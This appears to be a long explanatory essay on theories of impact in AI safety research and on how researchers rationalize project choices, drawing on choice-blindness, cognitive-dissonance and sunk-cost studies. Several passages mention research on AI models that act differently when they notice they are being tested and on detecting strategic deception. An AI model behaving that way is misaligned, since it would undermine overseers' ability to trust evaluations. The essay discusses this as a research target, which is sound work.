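# Theories of Impact Written After the Research Was Chosen

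## Theories of impact and how research projects are chosen

A theory of impact is a researcher's account of the steps by which a project will lead to a good outcome, such as fewer deaths from a disease or a smaller chance of a disaster. People in global development, charities and public policy usually call this a "theory of change". The practice of writing one has spread to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm.

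AI safety researchers rely on theories of impact because their daily work is so far from the harm they hope to prevent. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes its author's goal of reducing the chance that AI kills everyone, and that day's work, which was a security form for the Australian government, some evaluation submissions and the essay itself. Nobody can observe the form's effect on that risk, so for years, and perhaps permanently, researchers have to rely on an account of how one leads to the other where people in other fields would use evidence.

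A researcher can write a theory of impact at any time, including well after the project has begun. Some people pick a project because the problem interests them, it suits their career, or they already have the right tool, and work out later how it might help. Their theory of impact is then post hoc, a term that describes only when it was written.

### The parts of a theory of impact

Guides for researchers agree on most of the parts of a theory of change. *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, from Effective Thesis, an organisation that advises students on thesis topics, lists four: a goal, the outcomes needed to reach it, the outputs of the thesis, and the assumptions behind each step. The form in *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026), from the Agile Initiative, an Oxford programme of short research projects for policymakers, adds boxes for context, inputs and activities.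 The Initiative's staff report that research teams have most trouble with the outcomes, meaning what other people do with the outputs. This is plausible, because a researcher controls her outputs, but to write down an outcome she has to name other people and guess how they will behave.

For safety research it helps to break the chain into five parts:

1. The result: what the project finds or builds.
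2. The decision-maker: the person or body who would use the result.
3. The change: what the decision-maker would then do differently.
4. The harm that this change avoids.
5. The assumptions that have to hold for each step to lead to the next.

Effective Thesis gives the example of a student whose thesis "analyses a charity's intervention aimed at reducing mortality rates." In the improved version, the student works with the charity's internal data and presents the findings to the charity. If the intervention works, the charity may expand it across the country or use the results to raise money. If it doesn't, the charity can redesign or stop it. This version is better because the two possible findings lead to different actions.

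The assumptions deserve more attention than they usually get, because a long chain of steps can easily fail. If a theory has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a one in three chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* accepts this but still recommends a detailed story, because other people can criticise it step by step, and because failing to imagine even one such story is a very bad sign. The Agile Initiative also recommends the opposite exercise, a "theory of no change", in which researchers consider why their project might have no effect at all.

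A theory of impact may list several pathways, each a separate chain from a result to an outcome. Effective Thesis encourages students to count the skills and contacts they gain as one pathway, in case the main one fails. This is sensible, but it is a weak reason to choose one project over another, because almost any competent project would bring skills and contacts.

### Interpretability, sparse autoencoders and evaluations

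Interpretability is one of two kinds of AI safety research that come up often in arguments about theories of impact. It tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. A language model learns its weights, an enormous collection of numbers, in training instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand. It uses the weights to compute further numbers, the activations, for each text it receives. Nobody can tell why the model answered as it did just by looking at these numbers. *Mechanistic* interpretability works directly with the weights and activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by researchers from many institutions, describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities.

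A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is one of the tools. Single units inside a model often respond to several unrelated things, so looking at them one by one explains little. An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train to split the model's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. They hope people can name each part, such as one that is active only for text about contract law. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a 2025 review of technical AI safety, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on this family of methods.

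An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it lies when the truth would put it at a disadvantage. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* points out that evaluations provide information about how safe a system is but do not make it safer. They can therefore do good only by influencing someone's decisions. Interpretability can help in more ways, since developers might also build its methods directly into training or monitoring, and this makes its theories of impact harder to specify.

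### Working back from an outcome

A researcher can connect a project to an outcome in two orders. In the first, which AI safety researchers call "backchaining", she starts with the outcome. In Effective Thesis's guide, she first asks what change she wants to see, what is holding it up, who could remove the obstacle, and what they would have to do differently. She then asks what a thesis could contribute. In the guide's example, the goal is less animal suffering through alternative proteins, and the obstacle is weak policy support. Policy advocates could remove it but lack evidence, so she chooses a thesis topic that would provide it.

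*Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* works through an example from AI safety, a job on a team that evaluates biological risk at a leading AI company. Evaluations only provide information, so they can help only if a regulator or a company acts on them to stop someone from building or releasing a dangerous system. A company is more likely to listen to its own evaluation team than to outsiders, so the job should be inside one. Biological risk is worrying enough that the company might hold a model back over it, and this particular evaluation tells the company something useful about that risk. The piece then identifies the biggest assumption, that the company has a reasonable chance of slowing down or adding protections because of what its own team finds. Someone who believes this should consider the job, and someone who doesn't has much less reason to, so the choice depends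 on the theory.

Much safety research aims at AI systems that do not exist yet, which leaves a gap between today's experiments and the outcome. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team connects the two, using a North Star, which is a stepping-stone goal on the way to safe AI, and a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. For example, one worry is that a model may notice when people are testing it and behave better as a result. The team wants people to be able to judge how trustworthy future models are, so its North Star is to stop models from acting differently under test. Its proxy task is to find a current model that acts differently under test and see whether researchers can suppress the behaviour.

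The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make you believe you had moved closer to the North Star. On a bad proxy task, a lie detector that catches only models that write down their intention to lie can score very well while missing the strategic deception that people worry about.

According to the team's own history, which it admits is stylised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked in this order on a project the team supervised. They wanted better control over fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. Their North Star was to control what a model learns when its data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For the proxy task, they trained a model on data in which every example carried such a cue and tried, without altering the data, to stop the model from learning it. Several methods failed and the choice of dataset changed, but the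 goal did not.

Working back from a goal favours outcomes people can already foresee. A commenter on the Google DeepMind document objected that it is nearly impossible to give a theory of impact in advance for the greatest breakthroughs, and offered Newton and Darwin as examples. The team concedes that undirected work may produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do.

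### Working forward from a project

In the second order, the project comes before the theory of impact. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview about his research at the AI company Anthropic, Ethan Perez describes working both "top down" from a problem and "bottom up" from a promising technique or result. When he works bottom up, he has a rough idea of how the technique or result relates to safety and figures out what it is useful for during the project or afterwards. He once woke up wondering how a model would respond to a certain question about its own situation, tried it, got an interesting result, and only then felt he understood how to study whether models know when they are being tested.

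Perez defends this by arguing that the first experiments take only a few hours or a day, so little time is lost if a direction turns out not to matter. That seems right for a day's work, but the argument is much weaker for a project that has already taken six months. He also thinks purely bottom-up work suits junior researchers badly unless a mentor points them in a good direction, and he describes many of his own projects as mixtures, with the topic chosen top-down and the method bottom-up.

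Forward work can also begin from a tool, and then finding an outcome it might serve is almost too easy. *Impact stories for model internals*, the write-up of a 2023 workshop exercise, lists eleven ways one family of methods might make AI safer, from auditing models for dangerous knowledge to "scientific understanding". The organiser meant the list to start discussion and endorsed none of it. He or she also asked how complete an explanation of the model each story requires, and whether the story needs the model's internals at all or a simpler method would do, which is a question that researchers who start with a tool have a reason to skip.

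If a researcher can find *some* story for her project, that is weak evidence that the project is a good one. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* contains a sound chain of steps from talking to friends and family about extinction risk to an international agreement on AI. It then asks whether having those conversations is the best thing a person could do, which the chain cannot establish.

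In *chase capability*, Mukherjee quotes the machine learning researcher John Schulman's distinction between idea-driven research, where someone reads a paper and thinks of a better way to do what it did, and goal-driven research, where someone wants a particular result and uses whatever method achieves it. Goal-driven research in this sense is different from research chosen by its theory of impact. The goals Schulman has in mind are new AI capabilities, and a researcher can pursue those without having a theory of impact.

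Google DeepMind's team allows forward work if researchers start in a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, follow their curiosity for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then look for a proxy task that confirms they have found something. They may choose the task to fit their findings, but if they can't find one after a genuine effort, the team counts that against the project and advises moving on. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin began this way, by comparing a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The differences clustered at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model doubles back on itself. Venhoff and Arcuschin hypothesized that the base model could already double back but was poor at judging when to. They then chose a proxy task that could have failed, in which the base model wrote and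 the reasoning model decided when it should double back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Readers can't tell from a finished chain in what order the work was done. The chain about models that behave well under test looks like a good example of working backwards from a goal, and the team presents it that way. But according to the same document, Anthropic's work on this problem with its model Sonnet 4.5 began with someone wondering what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use.

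Researchers also choose projects for reasons other than impact. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists the questions that Dane Sherburn, then in a training programme for safety researchers, used to rank his options. The first is whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces the risk from AI. Others concern how well his mentor could guide the project, how soon he would get feedback, how long it would take and how much it excites him. These are all acceptable reasons, but it is a problem when a researcher chooses a project because it is exciting and then gives the believable story as the reason.

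### A sample statement

A hypothetical researcher already knows how to train sparse autoencoders. When a new model comes out, she starts training one on it. Some weeks later she needs a theory of impact, and she writes, "Better understanding of model internals will help make advanced AI safe."

Nearly everything is missing from the sentence. It contains no result, since "better understanding" could mean a finding about deception or a tidier catalogue of how the model represents French verbs. It names no decision-maker who would do anything differently, and the only harm it names is "unsafe AI" in general. She would also need to assume at least that the parts her autoencoder finds reflect how the model really works, that lessons from this model carry over to more advanced ones, that someone with power over those models will hear of these lessons, and that no method using fewer resources would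 have taught the same thing. The sentence doesn't mention autoencoders, so any project on the inside of any model could use it unchanged.

A theory of impact isn't flawed just because it is short. The entry on *Sparse Coding* also gives a one-line theory of impact, which goes from splitting a model's activity into basic components to identifying "deception and other misbehaviors". It at least names a use, though it too leaves out who would make a decision based on the work. A line in a catalogue can summarize a longer argument made elsewhere, so it matters more whether the researcher can supply the missing parts when asked.

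She may find that she can't, at least for this project. Effective Thesis gives an example very close to hers, a thesis that "focuses on mechanistic interpretability because AI Safety is an important problem." The guide's stronger version names a company and a policy for it to adopt, but the project is now a comparison of safety protocols for releasing AI models, with no interpretability in it. The guide doesn't comment on the switch, but the theory of impact improved because the project changed.

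Her statement is post hoc. Whether it is also a rationalization, a reason that did not produce her choice and whose failure would not change it, depends on facts about her that no sentence can settle. Someone who worked back carefully from an outcome can write just as vaguely, and a fluent writer can fill in all five parts for a project she would never drop. Still, four features of a statement give grounds for suspicion:

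- No result could count against the claim. Whether her autoencoder finds thousands of parts that people can name or none, she can go on believing that better understanding will help.
- The statement names no decision-maker.
- The impact runs through "understanding", with no word on what anyone would understand or what they would use it for.
- The statement stays the same as results come in. One version of her sentence cannot show this. It takes a second, written after the experiments, to see whether anything she learned has changed it.

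## Rationalization, and how it differs from finding a reason late

A rationalization is a reason that did not lead to the choice and would not change the choice if it turned out to be false. A simple test for a research project is to ask whether the researcher would drop the project or look for another reason if she learned that her stated reason was false.

Suppose a colleague convinces the researcher who justified her autoencoder project as a way to gain better understanding that nothing she learns from this model will carry over to more advanced ones. If she stops, that justification was what kept her working on the project. If she spends the afternoon writing a new one, about auditing the models people use today, then something else kept her working on it, probably that she likes training autoencoders.

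The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe how people rationalize in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2016). A person favours a conclusion because of something that is no evidence for it, such as self-interest. The same thing biases her search for a justification, and the justification she settles on doesn't mention it. In their example, a newspaper seller mistakenly gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it. Within a few steps she has decided that a man who can't hand out change shouldn't sell newspapers, that he sold her wet ones last week, and that nearly everyone keeps the money in such cases. If she had watched somebody else pocket the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

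Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two diagnostic questions. The first, which is close to the test above, is whether the person would have held her conclusion about as firmly without the justifications she gives. The second is whether she would have found those justifications good enough if she had not already wanted the conclusion. The second question is useful because a researcher can put it to somebody else. For example, a colleague with no fondness for autoencoders can read the sentence and say whether it would persuade him to spend six months on one.

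They don't treat either question as a definition, since a rationalizer can pass both. She may find a reason that would have convinced anybody, and she may also run out of reasons. They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 account of motivated reasoning, which is thinking steered by a wish for a particular answer. In her account, wishes affect what people remember when they look for reasons, but even someone who badly wants a conclusion may have to give it up if she can't find a justification that is at least minimally plausible. How easily people rationalize therefore depends on how many plausible reasons they can find. Interpretability has plenty, and the 2023 workshop exercise on model internals produced eleven.

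The test also needs care when a researcher has several reasons for her work. If one pathway fails and she carries on because of another that she already believed in, that isn't a sign of rationalization. The test should be what she would do if all her pathways failed together. She might reasonably spend a week looking for another use for her work before giving up, but it is a bad sign if she would keep looking until she found one.

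### Timing and the counterfactual test

A theory of impact can be a rationalization whether it was written before or after the research was chosen, but writing it afterward doesn't make it one. The examples in this table are invented.

| | If the reason failed, the choice would change | If the reason failed, the choice would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The theory of impact came before the choice** | A researcher thinks an AI company will hold back a dangerous model if its own staff find the danger, so she takes a job there testing for biological risk. If she learned that the company ignores its testers, she would leave. | A researcher has a favourite method and writes a theory of impact for an application before committing to the project. Reviewers refute the theory. She submits the same project with a new one. |
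| **The theory of impact came after the choice** | A researcher asks a model some odd questions out of curiosity and finds that it behaves differently when it seems to be under test. He realises that developers could use this to check their test results, and continues for that reason. If they had no use for it, he would stop. | A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder because she knows how. Weeks later she writes that better understanding will help make AI safe. If someone refuted this, she would write something else. |

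Both examples in the right-hand column are rationalizations. This is easy to overlook in the application because its date looks respectable. The curious researcher's reason is honest, though he found it late.

People often fall somewhere between rationalizing and finding a reason late, and where they fall can change. A researcher might drop her project if its reason failed in the first month but not after a year, so the test's result holds only for a particular time. Someone can also begin with an honest reason, learn that it was false, and keep going anyway. Her original statement was not a rationalization, but the next justification she writes probably is.

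### Hard cases

Two researchers can write the same sentence and get different results on the test. Suppose both write, "Our detector will let a developer check a model for deception before release." The first spent a month asking a developer's staff what they lacked, then built what they described. The second has made detectors for years and added the sentence because a form required one. If the developer then abandons its check, the first stops or goes back to find out what the staff need now, while the second changes "a developer" to "a regulator". Rationalization must therefore be a relation between a person and a statement, so a critic who has only the statement can fairly call it vague or wrong, but not a rationalization.

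A different difficulty arises when a reason found late starts to guide the research. Suppose a researcher starts because a question amuses him, and three months later sees that the answer would help developers judge their own tests. He then cancels two experiments he was looking forward to, because they have no bearing on that. The new reason did not lead him to start the project, but it now determines what he works on, and he would stop if it failed. By the definition, this is not rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe the same thing for beliefs as "basis shifting", in which someone adopts a view without good grounds, happens to find good ones, and from then on holds the view because of them. They note that philosophers who admit to past bias could use this to defend opinions that have hardly changed, and that the defence might sometimes even be reasonable. "Sometimes" seems right,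 because anyone can claim that his basis has shifted. The researcher's claim is believable because he cancelled the experiments. He should still tell the story in its real order, because presenting a late idea as an early one is a separate fault, known in experimental science as HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

In the opposite case, the statement came first but rests on evidence picked to suit it. *The Bottom Line*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, explains what is wrong with this. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Various signs give weak evidence about which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond" at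 the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favour A. A curious inquirer lists all the signs for both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes at the bottom that B has an 85 percent chance of holding the diamond.

The two pages may look alike, and every sign the arguer lists may be true. But he would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were, so it is evidence only about who paid him more, whereas the inquirer's conclusion would have changed with the signs. A researcher with a favourite tool may write her theory of impact on Monday and commit to the project on Friday, but if she collected only points in the tool's favour, she had reached her conclusion before Monday.

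Yudkowsky advises asking what rule really determined the conclusion. In his example, a driver whose brakes squeal dreads the bill and starts looking for reasons why the car might be fine. The driver's real rule is "Never repair anything expensive", and he will be only as safe as that rule makes him, however good his reasons sound. A researcher's rule might be "train an autoencoder on every new model". That could be a good rule, but the theory of impact she writes afterwards doesn't make it better.

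In a sequel called *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes reasoning, which runs forward from evidence to a conclusion nobody knew in advance, from rationalization, which runs backward from a fixed conclusion to evidence that would support it. He grants that scientists' pride in their pet hypotheses drives science forward, but would rather they designed experiments that could change their beliefs either way. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he almost always surprises graduate students looking for a topic by asking which question they would most like to answer, among those they don't know the answer to. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests the students had been looking for topics in some other way.

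Yudkowsky meant all this as a caution about one's own thinking, and he warns that "my opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that being quick to see rationalization in other people can be a rationalization for ignoring them. Both warnings apply to anyone whose job is to read other people's theories of impact.

### Lying and safetywashing

Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from rationalization, because a rationalizer must accept, at least weakly and for the moment, that her justification supports her conclusion. A researcher who writes "preventing pandemics" on a form, knowing that it isn't her reason, is lying. If she believes it as she writes it, but will as readily believe something else next year, she is rationalizing. Asking people to be honest may therefore help with lying, but it does little about rationalization, since the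 rationalizer thinks she is already being honest.

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary work as safety work, and critics have accused some safety benchmarks of it. It is about whether the work is labeled accurately, whereas rationalization is about why somebody does the work. A company's press office can safetywash a project whose researchers never claimed to be doing it for safety. A researcher can also rationalize a project that is real safety work. Her reason then fails the test, but the project may still do good.

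### Explaining a choice one did not make

The easiest way to apply the test is to ask the researcher what she would do if her reason failed, but people can be wrong about their own reasons without noticing. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

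People spotted the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to no more than 26 percent. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed more often, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Three raters, who did not know which explanations went with switched photographs, scored them for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no difference between these explanations and those for real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had picked, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them, so some trace of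 the original choice could survive.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. It makes a fluent, confident explanation poor evidence that the stated reason produced the choice, but it doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. Choosing between strangers' faces takes seconds and has no consequences, so there may not be much of a reason to remember. A researcher who spent months choosing a project has notes and emails to check her memory against, and her project wasn't secretly swapped for another, as the faces were.

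People who argue for a living don't seem to rationalize less than others, though the evidence that Schwitzgebel and Ellis review is limited. In experiments by Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas swayed their judgments as much as it swayed other people's. The philosophers were also at least as likely as others to endorse a general principle afterwards that made the swayed judgments look consistent. Other research they cite found that the tendency to favour one's own side is largely independent of intelligence, and that people think themselves less biased than others. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that scientists rationalize too, at least on moral and philosophical questions. A theory of impact for AI safety resembles a philosophical question in the respects they think matter: people care about the answer, it depends on many judgments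 of plausibility, and nothing will soon prove it wrong.

### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing something may also make people like it more. In Jack Brehm's free-choice study of 1956, participants rated a set of items, chose between two that they had rated about the same, and then rated the items again. Their ratings of the chosen item rose and their ratings of the rejected one fell. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published the following year, explains this change as a way to ease the discomfort of having given up something with good points for something with bad ones. If the effect is real, a researcher who wavers between two equally promising projects may sincerely believe a month later that the one she chose was much better.

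Psychologists repeated Brehm's result many times over the next fifty years. Then Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that his design produces the same result even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imperfect and a choice gives the experimenter more information about what the person already liked.

Suppose everyone in a group ranks poster A two places above poster B, but three quarters of them actually like A better by three places and the other quarter like B better by one. The ranking is right on average, since 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2. Each person then chooses the poster they really prefer, and everyone ranks the posters again, this time accurately. Those who chose A now rank it three places ahead instead of two, a move of one place towards their choice. Those who chose B now rank it one place ahead instead of two behind, a move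 of three places towards their choice. The average move towards the chosen poster is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 places, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

A control group that ranks twice without choosing does not solve the problem. Experimenters who made that comparison usually left out the choosers who picked the item they had ranked lower, on average about a quarter of all choosers. They couldn't leave out the same sort of people from the control group, because nobody there had made a choice. In other experiments, Chen and Risen had people do all their ranking before they chose. The rankings still moved apart in the direction of the later choice, so the choice can't have caused the movement.

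In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is mathematically incorrect as stated, though they recovered a more limited version. The poster example depends on the first ranking being right on average, and under other assumptions the effect can shrink or disappear. Even with this correction, Brehm's design can't distinguish a changed preference from one that the choice merely revealed. Chen and Risen say their criticism doesn't prove that choices leave preferences unchanged.

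A better experiment would use choices that reveal nothing about what people like. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 for how happy a holiday there would make them. They then told the participants that two destinations would flash up too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to choose the one on the left or the right. In fact, only nonsense characters appeared. After each choice, the screen showed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated equally, with a star over the one they had supposedly chosen.

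When people rated the destinations again, their ratings rose for the starred ones and did not change for the rejected ones. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and the ratings did not change. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the dispute, confirms that blind choices avoid Chen and Risen's objection, though it finds other flaws in an earlier blind-choice study with children and monkeys.

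The result from Sharot and colleagues is probably real but small. Ratings of the starred destinations rose by at most 0.12 of a point on a six-point scale. The difference between the changes for chosen and rejected destinations was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the holidays were hypothetical. An effect of this size might tip someone between two similar projects, but it can't explain why people stay with one for years.

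### Sunk costs and the search for a rationale

A researcher six months into a project has something that the holiday raters lacked, namely a cost she can't get back. The economists Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, offer a model of how such costs lead people to rationalize. A person acts, learns something about the world, and acts again. When she picks her second action she also picks a "rationale", a set of preferences or beliefs that she could plausibly hold, and she makes both choices so as to maximize

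(1 − γ) × u + γ × (v − v\*)

Here u is the real value to her of what she has done and is about to do, and v is its value according to the rationale. v\* is the most she could have got, according to the same rationale, if she had known at the start what she knows now. The bracket is zero when the rationale makes her whole course of action look like the best one, and negative when it makes her past look like a mistake. The weight she gives the bracket is γ, which is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 she is the standard agent of economics, who ignores costs she can't recover.

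In their example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, and there is a snowstorm on the day. The game is worth 180 to him and the drive through the storm costs him 200. He is down 100 if he stays at home and down 120 if he goes (180 − 200 − 100), so he should stay at home. But if he stays, no rationale can make the ticket look like a good purchase, and his total is −100. If he goes, he can tell himself that the game is worth 300 or more to him. On that view he was right to buy the ticket and right to drive, so the bracket is zero and his total is (1 − γ) × (−120). This is greater than −100 whenever γ is above one sixth, so he goes. If the ticket had been free, he would have stayed at home, because he would have had no mistake to rationalize.

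Bob's new enthusiasm for basketball serves the same purpose as a theory of impact written after a disappointing experiment. The model also predicts when people will cut their losses. Suppose Bob had paid $100 for a financial option that would lose him another $20 if he exercised it in the snow. He would let it lapse, because more money is better under every rationale. If the model carries over to research, a project with an agreed measure of success should be easier to abandon than one whose benefit is "understanding", because people can always decide that understanding is worth a bit more than they used to think.

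The model predicts that people who must state a belief before they see the evidence will revise it too little, compared with people who state a belief only afterwards. This is awkward for the advice to write a theory of impact early, because a researcher who does so may later want to defend the theory she wrote down.

Eyster and colleagues point to a 2013 experiment by Arad, who removed the flaw from Brehm's design and still found that people valued an option more after choosing it. They also cite recent work on responsibility for sunk costs. Martens and Orzen (2021) found in the laboratory that people honoured sunk costs much more when they had made the original investment themselves. Guenzel (2021) studied companies whose acquisitions cost more than planned, for reasons that arose only after the decision. The extra cost made a company less willing to sell what it had bought, but this effect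 was much weaker if the chief executive who led the purchase had left. Other studies have found no sunk-cost effect.

The same equation has a second reading that involves no self-deception. An employee will behave just like Bob if her boss judges her past decisions and she has some influence over the standards the boss uses. In that case γ measures her influence. This may be the more realistic reading for a researcher who reports to a funder. Since the behaviour is the same under both readings, one can't tell from it alone whether she has persuaded herself or is only trying to persuade the funder.

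None of these studies observed scientists choosing projects. Their participants chose between photographs, considered imaginary holidays, or made decisions about money. The company executives come closest because their decisions were large and had their names attached. The experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that did not produce their choices. They don't show how many theories of impact are like this, or whether any particular one is. To find out, someone would have to ask researchers at the start what would make them stop, wait until it happened to some of them, and count how many stopped.

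### The case for rationalization

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalization, which has so far looked like a plain fault, has a use. In ordinary rational action a person starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. A rationalizer starts with what she has done, makes up beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible, and often adopts them. Cushman explains why people would have evolved this tendency by arguing that reasoning is only one of the things that guide them well. Natural selection, practice and other people's experience have shaped instincts, habits and social norms that also guide people well, but none of these is a belief that a person could reason with.

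Cushman's example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then concludes that they are, it has explained its own behaviour wrongly but gained a true belief that it can use elsewhere. He calls this a useful fiction, and claims only that it helps on average, not in every case. Rationalization would do harm if people's actions came only from sound reasoning or from plain mistakes. For example, someone who wants a cookie from the kitchen but walks into the living room by accident should not conclude that the cookies are in the living room.

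An experienced researcher's attraction to a problem might carry information in the same way. She may sense that a method will turn something up before she can say why, and the theory of impact she writes later may be her first attempt to explain it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Rationalization* makes a similar point by imagining Einstein arriving at relativity and then trying to understand how he got there.

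Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, names two more benefits. People who have given a reason come under pressure to be consistent with it, which helps them work out which reasons are good ones to act on. They also make meaningful patterns out of options that were merely permissible. A researcher who has said her detector is for developers may come to feel that she should talk to some. Another, who has finished three unrelated projects, may notice a theme when he describes them together and choose the fourth because of it. These seem like real benefits, but in both examples the benefit arrives when the invented reason starts to affect what the researcher does, and by then it is becoming an honest reason found late.

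Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that rationalization makes criticism from colleagues ineffective, because by definition it hides the person's real basis for her view. If a critic refutes the reason she gives, she will just find another one.

In a commentary published with Cushman's article, other psychologists treat the main parts of his claim as open empirical questions. They ask how often people's past actions determine their later attitudes, whether the made-up reasons guide later decisions, and whether rationalizing leaves people better off. The long-term studies they cite found that attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes. If that holds for researchers, most of them may be working on what they already believed in.

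The commentators describe an experiment with moral dilemmas. Changing the race of the people who would be sacrificed changed which general moral principle participants endorsed. Participants then applied the same principle to the next dilemma, even though the race of the victims was now different. So a reason made up to fit one judgment can go on to shape later ones, much as Cushman says, and in this case the prejudice behind the first judgment influenced the next one too.

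Whether a researcher's instinct is worth turning into a theory of impact depends on where she got it. Infants pull back from edges because, over a very long time, creatures that didn't tended to fall off. A researcher's taste comes from experiments that worked, papers that reviewers accepted and talks that people enjoyed, so she can probably use it to predict which projects will yield a clean result. But she gets hardly any feedback on which projects made a disaster less likely, so she has had little chance to develop an instinct for impact, which is the subject of her theory.

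## Choosing projects by interest, career fit and available tools

Researchers who don't work back from an outcome tend to choose a project because it interests them, because it suits their career, or because they already have the right tool. All three can be good reasons, because the good a project does depends partly on who does it. A rough formula is

impact = importance × productivity

A project's importance is how much good it would do if an average researcher worked on it, and productivity is how much more or less than average a given researcher would get done on it. Interest, career fit and familiar tools mostly affect productivity. It is a mistake for a researcher to count them toward importance as well, by deciding that the problem she enjoys must matter most.

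### Interest and suspicious convergence

A researcher's interests affect which projects she considers before she chooses one. If she enjoys a subject, she reads more about it and has more ideas in it, so when she lists ten possible projects, seven may come from that subject.

Interest is a legitimate reason to choose a project when it makes a researcher's work better or faster. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that doing work you are excited about often makes you significantly more productive, though it doesn't say by how much. A commenter on *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, loves studying science, mainly because it is exciting, but guesses that an hour of applied mathematics or computer science would have been more useful for safety research. The commenter would still advise a young person who finds science more fun to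 give it *some* time, because people study what excites them much more efficiently.

It is less plausible that the most interesting project is also the most important one. Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, explains why in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she mainly cares about human welfare. Oliver answers that the opera turns out to be best for human welfare too. Lewis's argument against Oliver has five steps:

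1. Options that score well by one standard often score fairly well by another, but the relationship is loose.
2. When there are many options and the relationship is loose, the best option by one standard is rarely the best by the other.
3. So it is unlikely that something a person already favoured is also the best by a new standard.
4. People who are attached to something tend to find reasons why it is best by whatever standard comes up.
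5. So when someone announces that his favourite is also the best by the new standard, we should suspect attachment.

Lewis gives two reasons for the second step. First, people who push hard for one thing give up some of another. Fit people can usually both run and throw, but elite runners and elite throwers train differently. Second, only one option is best by the first standard, but many are nearly as good, and one of those will probably, by chance, do better on everything else that matters. The fastest servers in tennis are not the best players, even though a fast serve helps.

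If interest and importance were unrelated, a researcher's favourite among ten projects would be the most important one time in ten. They are probably somewhat related, since people get interested more easily in problems they think matter, so suppose the figure is three times in ten. Suppose also that researchers always say their favourite is the most important when it is, and say so half the time when it isn't. Out of 100 researchers, 30 will make the claim correctly and 35 wrongly, so someone who hears it should think it about 46 percent likely to be true (30 out of 65). If every researcher made the claim whether or not it was true, the listener should stay at 30 percent.

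These numbers are invented, but they show that an attached person's claim can still be evidence. Lewis likewise warns against the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Oliver may be both biased and right. Lewis thinks Eleanor should usually keep talking to him, partly because she may be wrong about his bias. Lewis also warns that people accused of bias can easily make the same accusation back.

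The argument is weaker when there are few options. A student whose supervisor offers her two topics has an even chance of preferring the more important one by luck. The argument is also weaker against modest claims. Nobody should be suspicious of a researcher who says her favorite project is also fairly important.

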